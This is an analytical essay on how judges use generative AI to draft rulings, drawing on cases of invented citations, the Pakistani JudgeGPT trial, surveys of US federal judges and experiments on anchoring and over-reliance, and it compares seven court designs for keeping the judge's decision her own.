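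MeriTalk reported that Wingate's order named plaintiffs and defendants who weren't parties to the case, misquoted a statute and relied on declarations from four people unconnected to the case. In his letter, he explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*, 2025). Courts describe the permitted use of AI in very similar terms. The clerk may have used AI only to draft and not to decide, but the order still rested partly on evidence that didn't exist.

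In Neals's case, a law school intern used ChatGPT for legal research in a securities lawsuit, and the ruling attributed invented quotations to the defendants. Neals called its release "human error", according to Fox News' *Federal judges acknowledge court ruling errors*. His chambers already prohibited generative AI for research and drafting, so he may not have known there was AI output to check. The case is therefore weaker evidence of automation bias in judges, who can't be more vigilant about AI use they don't know about. But it shows that the ordinary review of a junior's work can fail to catch a machine's mistakes.

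A Quebec judgment may be another example, but nobody has confirmed that AI was involved. In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Superior Court judgment for more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case appeared to cite decisions that don't exist. The defendants have appealed, alleging that the judgment includes fake Supreme Court of Canada case law, according to National Magazine's *Where's the source for this?*. La Presse's report gave Quebec's courts more reason to write their guidelines quickly.

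The same court dealt with a clearer case involving an arbitrator, a private decision-maker the parties appoint instead of going to court. Ziegler and Cyr (2026) explain in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award* that the court annulled the arbitrator's decision because he had relied on non-existent cases, probably generated by AI, and had effectively delegated the drafting of his reasons. He relied on no other authorities. According to Administrative Law Matters, the court accepted that a decision might survive if its AI errors were peripheral. A judge could therefore copy a good deal from a model without having the ruling annulled, as long as the detectable mistakes weren't central to it.

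### Errors that are harder to see

An invented case is probably the easiest AI error to catch, because anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether the case exists. If a false citation gets through, either nobody checked it or somebody checked it carelessly. It is then hard to believe that anyone compared the draft's account of the evidence with a 5,000-page transcript.

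This inference applies to the rulings in question but is much weaker for judges in general. Two American orders are a tiny fraction of the rulings that federal courts issue, and judges who remove false citations before signing don't make the news. To generalize, we would need to know how many rulings began as AI drafts, how many of those drafts contained errors, and how many errors the judges removed.

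Published counts can't supply those figures. Another article in National Magazine reports 249 fictitious citations flagged by Canadian judges and adjudicators, mostly in documents from the parties, and notes that the data exclude any citation nobody caught. The undercount is probably far worse for subtle errors. Suppose 1,000 poorly checked rulings contain ten invented cases and 50 misstatements of the evidence. The losing lawyers look up every case and find nine of the ten, but they find only ten of the 50 misstatements because those require a search of the transcript. A count of the errors found would miss one invented case and 40 misstatements, all of which would remain in the rulings.

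Judges' own reports have a similar limitation. In the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026), 22 judges tested a set of restricted AI tools, mainly for revising and translating text. The court required them to verify everything, but 47% of the 19 who answered the final survey agreed that the output needed significant verification before they used it. The others may well have been right when the tool was only polishing a paragraph they had written themselves. The court documented fewer than ten invented or inaccurate answers in all its tests and 893 sessions of use, but its count depended partly on judges noticing them.

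One of the tools, which corrected the format of legal citations, got nine of ten test questions right. On the tenth, it invented the first name of an article's author. Users nevertheless gave it a satisfaction rate of 90.9%, and the court suggested that they valued its general reliability and "may not notice edge cases". A wrong first name is harmless, but users could also miss a more serious error, such as a wrong expiry date for a time limit.

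So far, the most dependable check on false citations has been opposing lawyers, who have a reason to look for them. In 2024, Justice David Masuhara of British Columbia encountered two invented cases that the opposing lawyer had discovered. In a later case before him, a lawyer could find only one of 20 authorities that the other side had cited. Masuhara now asks the parties for copies of the decisions they cite. This exposes invented cases, but not cases that the draft misdescribes or leaves out.

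Usually no opposing party checks a judge's draft for mistakes until the ruling is public, and sometimes none does even then. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so if AI drafted a judgment in one of the other cases and overlooked a defect, the ruling would probably stand.

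## Whether judges stay within the limit in practice

A drafting limit works only if judges follow it or someone notices when they don't. Courts know little about how often either happens, because judges usually use chatbots with no one else present. The main exception is Pakistan, where researchers gave judges an AI assistant and recorded what the judges typed.

### The JudgeGPT trial

Mehmood and colleagues built the assistant, JudgeGPT, with Pakistan's judiciary. The country has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial courts hold most of the 2.26 million pending cases. About half of all trial judges volunteered for the study. The researchers randomly divided these 1,559 judges into three groups:

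- 1,197 judges received JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it.
- 180 judges received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law.
- 182 judges took the general course and did not receive JudgeGPT.

The first group is so large because the national judicial academy wanted more judges to have the tool and its course.

JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. When a judge types a question, the tool searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes by keyword, gives the ten best-matching passages to the model, and produces an answer with footnotes linking to them. Instructions that the judge can't see tell the model to help "in all of his/her work", including research, summaries, drafting and translation, and to cite only the cases supplied. The published instructions don't tell it to refuse when a judge asks who should win a case.

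The course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks and practical assignments. It recommended using the tool to improve text and summarise documents, and warned that broad legal questions were likely to produce invented answers. Pakistan's Supreme Court also told judges to verify the tool's references and preserve human oversight.

This limit is looser than the Canadian or English ones, so the trial shows how judges use AI when they have a lot of freedom, not how often they break a strict rule.

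### What the judges asked for

The researchers had a language model sort the judges' prompts by purpose. The examples in the table paraphrase the ones they gave it.

| Purpose of the prompt | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | Nearly 60% | What is the time limit for asking a court to review its ruling? |
| Carrying out a task the judge had specified | About 20% | Correct the grammar in this judgment |
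| Delegation | About 20% | Here are the facts. Who should win? |

Delegation means asking the AI to assess which decision is right, or to write reasons or orders without substantial input from the judge. Mehmood and colleagues conclude that judges "do not appear to use JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision-maker". That fairly describes most of the prompts, but the fifth that delegated work is a large share. JudgeGPT had received about 378,000 prompts by May 2026, so if the share held throughout, about 75,000 of them delegated part of a judge's work.

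The appendix has figures for 805 individual judges. On average, 8% of a judge's conversations included a question about what the ruling should be in a specific case. One judge described two brothers' dispute over a business that may have belonged to their late father, and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" The median share is above zero, so according to the classification, at least half of the judges made such a request at least once.

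That last finding is uncertain because the median is just under 1%, and a model that mislabelled one conversation in a hundred could produce it. Some of the requests may also have been homework about invented cases, because the JudgeGPT course set five assignments that required judges to use AI.

Even if a judge really did ask an AI tool for a decision, that doesn't prove she followed its answer. She may have already decided and wanted to see whether the tool agreed, which could be a sensible check. Nobody seems to have compared the tool's answers with the rulings that followed.

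In another respect, the figures probably understate how much the judges handed over. The researchers' instructions give "The defendant is acquitted. Draft the order." as an example of a task the judge has specified, in which the AI makes no judgment calls. But a judge who specifies only the acquittal leaves the model to come up with the reasons. By the researchers' standard, the judge in the builder's case would keep full control when she asks for reasons to dismiss the claim, even though the model came up with the goodwill explanation. Quebec's guidelines advise against this use. The published figures don't separate such requests from simple grammar corrections, so they don't show how common the requests were.

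This also makes the training results less encouraging. The JudgeGPT course led judges to use AI more for improving text and summarising, and less for broad legal questions. It also seems to have made them more likely to settle a decision themselves and have the AI carry it out. Supporters of a drafting limit want judges to work this way, but a similar way of working reinforced judges' biases in Liu's study of delegated reasons.

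Training also made judges use the tool much more. After 40 weeks, judges who had taken the JudgeGPT course had sent an average of more than 200 prompts each, compared with fewer than 50 for those who had taken the general course. So even if the JudgeGPT course had halved the share of prompts in which judges delegated, those who took it would still have delegated at least twice as often.

### Effects on the courts' work

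Pakistan publishes the number of resolved cases by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who received JudgeGPT and its course in March 2024. They estimate that courts in the median district, where about 20% of judges received them, resolved 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3% over the average. Judges with the tool didn't report working longer hours.

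The size of this effect is hard to believe, though overloaded courts will find it attractive. The appendix converts it into about 38 extra resolved cases a month for each judge with the tool, on top of the usual 115. From March to August 2024, the average registered user sent JudgeGPT only about 27 prompts a month, so each prompt would have had to produce more than one extra resolved case on average. The course may have made judges faster in other ways, and more judges received the tool that September, but these factors probably don't explain such a large gain.

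JudgeGPT may well save time, but the 6.3% figure is shaky for other reasons too. The appendix lists a maximum of 48 for the share of a district's judges who received the tool and course. A share can't exceed 1, so either the table or the data contains an error. The national total of resolved cases also rises sharply, from 1.8 million in 2022 to 3.3 million in 2023 and 5 million in 2024, and the study has only one year of results after the tool's introduction.

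Appeals per resolved case fell by a little less than 1% in the median district, which may be chance. This is mildly reassuring, because a court that rushed its cases would probably face more appeals. But people appeal only if they think they can win and can afford to try, and a draft that sounds too confident may discourage some of them. The rate at which higher courts reverse these rulings would be more informative, but it won't be known for several years.

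To measure writing quality, the researchers had a GPT model compare rulings that the same judge wrote before and after the training. The model rated the later ruling better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and its course, against 42% for judges without the tool. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the writing got worse. Two Pakistani lawyers who compared a sample of the same pairs agreed with the model 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (73%), so the model's ratings reflected something that lawyers recognise as quality.

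A clear, well-organised ruling can still favour the wrong party. In the builder's case, a fluent draft dismissing the claim would probably score higher than the judge's own awkward attempt to deal with the two payments.

The trial's measures don't show whether JudgeGPT changed who won. The paper's conclusion reports no increase in bias "in the case outcomes", but the appendix scores only the language the rulings use about women and Islam. The researchers collected more than 4,000 rulings by participating judges, so they could count who won in each group. That would show, for example, whether JudgeGPT made judges more likely to grant bail.

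Such a count would still miss influence that ran in both directions. If drafts changed five rulings in 100 in favour of claimants and another five against them, the totals would stay the same even though ten rulings had changed. To detect that, researchers would have to vary the drafts, but JudgeGPT's answers depended on what each judge asked.

### What American judges report

In the United States, researchers have had to rely on asking judges. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active federal judges below the Supreme Court for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026). Only 112 judges (22.3%) responded. Rodriguez, the Texas judge, is a co-author of the paper.

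Just over 60% of the judges surveyed had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. The table shows the uses of AI reported by the 110 judges who answered that survey question. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Use | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Legal research | 33 | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 17 | 15.5% |
| Drafting documents not filed in cases, such as letters | 8 | 7.3% |
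| Informing decisions | 5 | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases | 3 | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases, such as rulings | 2 | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 2 | 1.8% |

Only two of the American judges surveyed said they used AI to draft filed documents, which a drafting limit allows, and the same number said they used it to make decisions, which the limit forbids. The low use of AI for drafting therefore doesn't show that judges stay within the limit. However, the survey didn't define "make decisions", so the two judges who reported doing so may have meant something trivial, such as scheduling.

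With numbers this small, the true share for either use could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 6.4%, or between about four and 110 of all 1,738 judges. Even this range assumes that the judges who didn't respond use AI the same way as those who did, and that everyone answered accurately.

Fifteen surveyed judges reported using at least one AI tool in their judicial work, then said two questions later that they didn't use AI. Three of them had reported using a tool every week. A judge who runs searches in Westlaw, a legal database with AI features, may not think of that as using AI, so these judges were probably not hiding anything. But if judges can't reliably report whether they use AI, they are unlikely to know how much it influences them.

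Judges know even less about their staff's use of AI. When asked how others in their chambers used it, one judge answered "I don't know" and another wasn't certain whether those colleagues used it at all. A third judge used no AI tools, but the judge's spouse did and passed on the research findings. A rule about what judges may type into a chatbot would not cover that arrangement.

About a third of the judges permit their staff to use AI, 20% formally prohibit it, 18% discourage it and 24% have no official policy. Some judges who permit AI restrict it heavily. One told the researchers of "a firm policy" against using it to generate the content of orders or opinions, LawNext reported. Such a policy works only if staff follow it. Judge Neals's chambers prohibited generative AI, but an intern's ChatGPT research still ended up in a ruling.

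The survey also dates from December 2025, and judges' habits are changing, as Rodriguez's decision to start using AI drafts shows. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* describes a National Center for State Courts report on judges who adopted generative AI early. Some of them use it to summarise long filings or draft written work, though they insist it should only speed up certain tasks. Because the judges were chosen as early adopters, the report can't show how common these uses are.

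The Pakistani and American figures aren't directly comparable, because the 20% is a share of prompts and the 1.8% is a share of judges. Most Pakistani trial judges also have more reason to ask AI for help, because they have little other help with drafting, while American judges have law clerks to write first drafts. Still, part of the gap may exist because the Pakistani researchers could read the prompts, while the American researchers could only ask judges about them. Quebec's pilot doesn't help settle this, because its restricted tools were mainly for revising and translating, which gave judges little opportunity to delegate a decision.

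### How breaches come to light

When a judge lets AI decide, it usually comes to light only because the judge made a careless mistake. The Spanish judge's ruling still contained the questions he had asked the chatbot. In Argentina, an appeal court reportedly annulled a conviction in October 2025 after a chatbot's phrase turned up in the ruling, apparently pasted in with the passage the chatbot had written. If the reports are right, the consequences there were far more serious than a fine for the judge.

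In both cases, the judge would probably have escaped notice by deleting one line. Such slips are also likely to become rarer, because a tool that writes straight into the court's template leaves no chatbot phrases to delete, and better models should produce fewer fake cases for the losing side to find. The number of known breaches could then fall even if judges delegated more.

Breaches are easier to find in logs than in rulings. JudgeGPT's records contained thousands of requests for it to decide or reason, which nobody could have detected by reading the rulings. Brazil's courts must keep a log of this kind, and an auditor could use it to check whether a judge asked the AI for a decision before making one.

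But a tool's logs show only what judges asked that tool. In Mehmood and colleagues' follow-up survey, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week. They must have been using other tools, and the researchers have no record of what they asked. The number of people using JudgeGPT each month fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of about 1,500 with accounts. Some of those who stopped may have given up on AI, but others may have switched to a newer public chatbot. If courts discipline judges based on logs, judges will have a good reason to make questionable requests on their personal phones.

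Software that detects AI-written text could catch some of this use, because it examines the ruling and doesn't depend on which tool the judge chose. The Pakistani researchers ran one such program on a sample of rulings. For judges without JudgeGPT, it classified about 15% of the text as AI-generated. The share was about 9 percentage points higher for judges who had the tool and its course. That increase is uncertain, because it comes from only 191 judges and one of the researchers' statistical tests didn't rule out chance. The 15% suggests that AI text was entering rulings even when the court hadn't supplied a tool, although the program may have misclassified some human writing.

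Even software that detected AI text perfectly would be of limited use in enforcing a drafting limit, because the limit allows AI text. Detection wouldn't show whether the model polished reasons the judge had already worked out or generated the reasons itself. A court could use the software to choose which rulings to ask about, but the judge would then need some record of her own thinking, such as a dated note, to show that she had decided before using the model.

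The losing party has the strongest motive to look for a breach, but most rules don't require judges to disclose that they used AI in a particular case. A party who suspects a breach would still have to overcome the presumption that the judge decided independently.

So the evidence that breaches come to light is weak. This doesn't mean that secret delegation is widespread. A court with few known breaches could have judges who follow the rule, or it could be failing to detect breaches, and it can't tell which without logs or audits.

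### Whether the public would object

Experiments suggest that most people consider a hurried review of a machine's decision no less fair than a thorough one. Public pressure may therefore give courts little reason to make sure that reviews are thorough, and may not keep judges within the limit where detection is poor.

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants rated the fairness of decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Some participants rated a human's decision, some an algorithm's, and the rest a decision by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. According to Hermstrüwer's seminar summary, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), some participants read that the judge's review was thorough and others that it was brief.

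Participants thought the algorithm acting alone was less fair than a human judge. Adding a human reviewer removed this gap, even when the reviewer did very little. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate.

The result is a little surprising given earlier research by three of the same authors. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and to consider the case more thoroughly. Whether the parties had a proper chance to be heard mattered less. If people value thoroughness, a brief review shouldn't satisfy them. Perhaps they assume that any judge who signs a decision has thought about it properly,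 even when the description suggests otherwise.

These experiments are a limited guide to real courts. Participants rated other people's cases, and someone who has just lost their home may care a great deal about whether the judge spent an hour or a minute on the file. The algorithm also gave a recommendation rather than a written draft. A scandal about a real judge could change opinions in ways a short description can't.

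The participants, though, knew that an algorithm was involved and how closely the judge had checked it. Litigants normally know neither, so they have even less to react to. If a court with a growing backlog let its judges' review shrink from an hour to a minute, most people would probably still regard its rulings as fair, so the court couldn't rely on complaints to find out that its judges had stopped deciding cases.

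## Which limits protect judgment better

Complaints and careless slips won't reliably expose a judge who has stopped deciding cases herself, so courts need ways of working that help her decide independently. A draft can influence her through a figure it proposes, an argument it makes for one side, a fact it leaves out or a mistake she doesn't catch. At least seven designs could reduce that influence, but none prevents all four kinds.

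In a variation on the anchoring example, the burglar again planned the break-in at a house where a child was asleep. He also pleaded guilty at once and has since started drug treatment. The judge would again choose 18 months on her own, and a model that reads the file proposes 30 months. The table shows what she would see under each design.

| Design | Before she chooses a sentence | Afterwards |
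|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The file and a blank note, where she writes "18 months" and her main reasons | A draft based on her note |
| AI edits only | The file | Her own ruling, with the AI's suggested changes marked |
| No outcome or proposed figures | The file and a draft of the facts and law, with a blank for the sentence | The same draft, which she completes |
| Two opposed drafts | The file, a draft for immediate prison and a draft for a suspended sentence | The draft she prefers, which she edits |
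| Linked quotations | The file and a draft proposing 30 months, with links from its factual statements to their sources | The same draft, which she edits |
| Minimum reading time | The file for at least 20 minutes, then a draft proposing 30 months | The same draft, which she edits |
| Logs and audits | The file and a draft proposing 30 months | The same draft, while the system saves her requests and edits |

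A court can combine these designs. It would probably have to combine the last three with something else, because they leave the 30-month figure on her screen while she is still choosing.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

Researchers don't seem to have tested having judges decide before seeing an AI draft, but they have tested something similar with veterinary radiologists. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI tool's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses, then saw the tool's assessment and could revise.

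When the tool flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who diagnosed first. The tool flagged anything it rated at least 60% likely. Comparing findings just below and just above that threshold better isolates the flag's effect, because they should look much alike on the X-ray. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it, while those who diagnosed first reported 25% and 40%.

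Diagnosing first made the radiologists more independent but no more accurate. On the clearest findings, they were right more often than the other group when the tool was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). These gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy was about 90% in both groups and 94% for the tool alone. Earlier experiments with lay people also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one that found slightly better predictions when people answered first, one that found no difference, and one that found less reliance on wrong advice.

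A larger trial of a language model had a similar result. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after working out their own answers to difficult cases. Those who consulted it first scored 85% and the others scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who consulted it first scored about 9 percentage points higher, a statistically significant difference.

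So deciding first can make decisions worse when the machine is better than the person. That is a strong argument against deciding first in a hospital, but a weaker one in court, because no later test shows whether a sentence should have been 18 or 30 months, and because a court that limits AI to drafting promises the parties a judge's decision. The medical results apply more directly to an uncontested debt case with a checkable answer.

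It is hard to find a court where judges clearly decide before they see the AI's draft. The district court in Rotterdam may be an example. Advocatie reports that in a pilot, the court used AI to structure and word the reasons for a criminal sentence, and that judges and a court lawyer reviewed the text and changed it where necessary. The judges stressed that AI never made or prepared a decision, but Advocatie doesn't say whether they had decided on the sentence before they saw the AI's text.

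The Dutch courts have since been more cautious. De Rechtspraak's *Verantwoord en innovatief* (2025), a strategy the Dutch judiciary released with other internal documents, foresees a large role for AI in analysing big files and drafting rulings. But the documents bar staff from using the judiciary's own chatbot, RechtspraakGPT, on case documents or to support judicial decisions. Shenzhen's routine is a clearer example because the judge there makes an initial decision before the model generates reasons.

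The order of work protects the judge only if she decides before she sees any AI text about the case, including a summary. Iris van Domselaar and Isabella Banks of the University of Amsterdam warn that AI can affect what judges notice and consider important in a case, according to Mr. Online's *Onderzoekers waarschuwen* (2026). Suppose an AI summary of the burglary mentions the sleeping child but omits the drug treatment. The judge could then sincerely write "30 months" in her note, and a reviewer would see a properly dated decision.

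### When a recorded decision hardens

Writing a decision down may make it harder to change. The veterinary radiologists who made their diagnoses before seeing the tool's later changed only 70 of 10,560, about 5% of the ones the tool disagreed with. The published accuracy rates imply that the tool was right in roughly two thirds of the disagreements, judged by the majority view of other radiologists, so the participants kept many diagnoses they should have changed.

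Fogliato and colleagues point to known reasons for this, such as people's tendency to look for evidence that confirms their beliefs. They also cite research in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even though reversing had improved the result.

The doctors in Everett's trial were much more willing to revise their answers than the radiologists were. Those who answered first raised their average score from 75% to 82% after consulting the model. On the final diagnosis and next steps, their scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The radiologists saw only a flag and a percentage, whereas the doctors received a written comparison of their answer with the model's, including where and why they disagreed. That may explain the difference, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

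Numbers may be easier to shift than yes-or-no answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made their own estimate, then saw an AI tool's estimate and moved about halfway towards it. The AI's estimate influenced them more under time pressure. Some of that movement may have been sensible, if the tool was good. But if the judge in the burglary case did the same, her 18 months would become 24. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) notes that people often discount advice far from their first judgment, but that clinicians have moved towards an algorithm's estimate even when they strongly disagreed with it at first.

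Judges could therefore stick to a wrong outcome while their figures drift towards the AI's. A court can prevent the drift by never showing judges the AI's figure, even after they have recorded their own. If it does show the figure, the judge's note at least makes the drift visible, because anyone can compare 18 months in the note with 24 in the ruling.

A wrong outcome is harder to deal with, because the model's reasons can hide how weak the decision was. In the builder's case, the judge who notes "dismissed, no notice" gets back a persuasive argument about gestures of goodwill, which makes her note look better founded than it was. The judges in Liu's experiment who decided before giving reasons were also more confident than those who wrote their reasons first. Training can get judges to decide before they ask for a draft, as the JudgeGPT course apparently did, but it may not make them more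 willing to reconsider.

The note would help more if it also included the judge's reasons and the fact that counts most against them. She would then have to think about the homeowner's two payments before reading a model's argument for discounting them. It would also help if she asked the model for the best case against her decision before asking for a draft that supports it.

To get an independent second opinion from the model, a judge should give it only the file, in a new session. If she also pastes in her note, she may get her own opinion back and mistake it for confirmation. Everett and colleagues had instructed their model to analyse each case independently before looking at the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer influenced it anyway.

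### AI that only edits

If AI may correct only what the judge has written, it adds no facts, arguments or figures of its own, and the judge keeps whatever benefit comes from working out the reasons in writing. Quebec's rule is stricter, since it bars AI from even correcting draft judgments. *AI en rechtspraak* (2026), by Beekhof and de Kluiver, two lawyers at a Dutch district court, recommends a similar approach for parties in civil cases. It advises them to write the essential parts of a submission themselves and use AI only to polish the text, partly to protect their own understanding of the material.

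Editing can still change how a text comes across, as it did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, and it can sometimes change what the text says. In the burglary case, the tool might change "had thought about how to get in" to "carefully planned", and careful planning is a reason for a longer prison term.

Marking the changes helps, as long as there aren't so many that the judge accepts them all at once. A tool could apply corrections to spelling and punctuation automatically and ask her to approve any change to a word that describes a person, an intention or a degree of certainty. She would then have perhaps four changes to consider in the burglary ruling instead of forty.

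Of the seven designs, this one protects best against the model's reasoning and saves the least time, because the judge still has to write the whole ruling. It suits cases where the reasons matter most, such as an appeal whose ruling will bind other courts.

### Drafts that leave out the outcome and the figures

Leaving the prison term blank in the AI's draft is an easy way to prevent anchoring. The judge can't be drawn towards a proposed 30 months if she never sees it, and filling in the blank takes her no longer than correcting a number. The evidence that proposed figures influence decisions is good enough to justify this, even though it doesn't come from AI drafts.

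The sensible rule is to leave out of the draft any figure that the model itself generates, including a "starting point" or "typical" term. The judge still needs the value of the stolen jewellery, the legal maximum sentence and the terms the two sides have requested, although all of these can act as anchors. If she wants the usual range, she can look it up after recording her own figure.

But leaving the outcome blank doesn't make the rest of the draft neutral. The memos in Holvast and Mascini's survey recommended no outcome, yet one of them still influenced the judges. A draft that gives three paragraphs to the burglar's planning and half a sentence to his drug treatment points towards a long prison term even if it doesn't propose one.

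This design also works less well for yes-or-no outcomes. In the builder's case, a draft that sets out the facts and the law but not who wins has to leave out the argument about the two payments, which is the part the judge would most like help with. If the draft includes that argument, most readers will guess who wins.

### Two drafts with opposite outcomes

A court could instead let the model argue both sides. Research on considering the opposite view gives some reason to expect this to work. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with firm views on the death penalty to assess studies of whether it deters crime. Telling them to be fair and unbiased didn't reduce their bias towards their own views, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if its results had favoured the other side largely removed it.

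The method also reduces the influence of numbers to some extent. Mussweiler, Strack and a colleague had car experts value a used car after hearing someone else's suggested price. The price influenced the experts less when they first had to think of reasons against it. This seems more promising than countering the first number with a second, which doesn't substantially reduce the first number's effect.

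In both experiments, however, people had to do the thinking themselves. A judge who reads two finished drafts may just pick the better-written one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* has the closest set-up, in which a model writes arguments for each party and a judge reads both, but the judge is also a model, so the paper offers little evidence about how a person would respond.

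The two drafts also need to be equally good. A model that favours prison for burglars could write a strong draft for prison and a weaker one for a suspended sentence, and the judge would still feel she had considered both fairly. A court could test for this by having lawyers rate pairs of drafts without knowing which one the model would choose. It could also randomise which draft the judge reads first.

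Giving a judge two opposing drafts can also mislead her in a clear case, because two polished drafts make the question look evenly balanced. If 95 judges in 100 would grant a claim, a well-written draft refusing it is more likely to confuse her than to help.

When both sides have competent lawyers, the judge has already read the best argument for each, so two more versions add little beyond extra reading. The design is more useful when one party has no lawyer or didn't appear. A model could then write the argument that nobody made, although many legal systems don't allow the judge to rely on facts or claims that the party never raised.

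### Text that the judge can check against the record

Linking each statement in a draft to its source addresses mistakes rather than persuasion. Suppose the draft states that the burglar knew a child was upstairs. The link takes the judge to his police interview, where he said he noticed a toy on the stairs as he was leaving. She can see within seconds that the draft overstates what he said.

The way the tool produces the links affects how far she can trust them. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* describes systems that write an answer and then search for a source to support it, and others that find the relevant passages first and write only from those. In earlier research, finding the passages first led to fewer unsupported statements. The Los Angeles tool also found the passages first. Its cited recommendations helped most on requirements where students would otherwise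 have had to search long documents, cutting errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

Other experiments the paper cites suggest that explanations reduce over-reliance when they let people check a recommendation against evidence. A court that wants judges to catch mistakes should therefore prefer a short draft with links to the evidence over a long, well-explained one.

Highlighting protects judgment better because it leaves the judge with the original document. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiment, highlighting saved law students time, while summaries didn't. If that holds for judges, courts have little reason to risk a slanted summary of a document that a judge could read with highlighting. But the students worked on legal complaints, which are much shorter than the 5,000 pages of transcript in the Texas election case. A judge facing a deadline is unlikely to read that much from start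 to finish, even with highlighting.

Links and highlights don't show what the tool left out. If the draft never mentions the letter from the drug treatment clinic, there is no sentence about it for the judge to click on. Listing every document in the file that the draft doesn't cite would partly fix this. In the burglary case the list might have six entries, and the judge would easily notice "letter from clinic", but in a case with 1,000 exhibits the list would be too long to help.

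A tool could also show a confidence level for each statement. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), showing people the AI's confidence level helped them rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Asking them to reflect on their own confidence made little difference. But confidence levels are useful only if they are accurate, and their accuracy is much easier to test for a payment date than for a finding that a burglar is remorseful.

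### Minimum reading time

A system could keep the draft locked until the judge has had the file open for a set time. Fogliato and colleagues review experiments with similar measures, such as deliberately delaying an algorithm's advice. These measures improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but people took longer to decide. Liu's result for judges who waited a minute is consistent with these findings.

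Timing a judge's review doesn't show whether the judge is reading. A minimum time is also the same for a 10-page file and a 500-page file, unless the court sets it by length. At the Brazilian average of 8.6 final rulings a day, a 20-minute minimum would take up almost three hours of a judge's day.

How the judge spends the waiting period probably matters more than its length. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. A court could have the judge write her note during the locked period, which would make the minimum reading time a form of deciding first.

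### Logs with audits

A log doesn't change what the judge sees, so it protects her judgment only indirectly, by making it riskier for her to hand a decision to the tool and by letting the court measure what the tool does. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, similarly recommends recording each time a pathologist overrides the tool. It also recommends that pathologists do an independent first reading before they see any AI suggestions.

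The most useful record for a court would contain the judge's note, her requests, the AI's text and the final ruling. Suppose an auditor examines 200 burglary cases in which the judges' notes averaged 18 months, the model's proposals averaged 30, and the final sentences averaged 20. The sentences moved a sixth of the way from the judges' notes towards the model's proposals. A judge may have had a good reason in any single case, but an average shift of two months would need an explanation.

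A court could learn even more by withholding the draft at random in, say, one case in ten and having the judge write those rulings herself. If tenants then won 45% of the cases without a draft and 40% of those with one, the court would have evidence that drafts were influencing outcomes, provided it had enough cases to rule out chance. This is a practical version of the experiment that UK judges thought would take 500 years, and a large court system could run it within months.

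Auditors would have to read judges' private deliberations, which courts protect. A judge who expects a court president to read her doubts may stop writing them down. The court could give auditors only aggregate figures and let other judges open an individual record when a party makes a specific complaint. Logs also do not record what a judge types into her own phone.

### What the designs cost in time

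Critics can object that strict designs remove most of the time savings expected from AI. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* cites a controlled study in which GPT-4 made 59 law students much faster at legal drafting, with little change in quality. The table compares the designs' time savings and the evidence for each design.

| Design | What it mainly protects against | Evidence | Cost in time |
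|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The model's argument and figure, before she has her own view | Medical experiments with mixed results | Reading the file and writing a note |
| AI edits only | The model's facts, reasons and figures | Experiments on writing reasons first | Nearly all the writing |
| No outcome or proposed figures | Anchoring | Good for anchors in general, none for AI drafts | Almost none |
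| Two opposed drafts | One-sided argument | Experiments on considering the opposite, without AI | Reading a second draft |
| Linked quotations | Misstated facts | A trial with law students | Probably none, compared with checking by hand |
| Minimum reading time | Hasty acceptance | Experiments with delayed advice | The minimum itself |
| Logs and audits | Undetected delegation | Pakistan's logs exposed delegation; deterrence untested | Little for the judge, more for auditors |

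In the medical experiments, deciding before consulting the AI added little time. The veterinary radiologists averaged a little over three minutes per X-ray in either order. The doctors in Everett's study took about 11.5 minutes per case when they answered first and 10.5 when they consulted the model first, a difference that could be due to chance.

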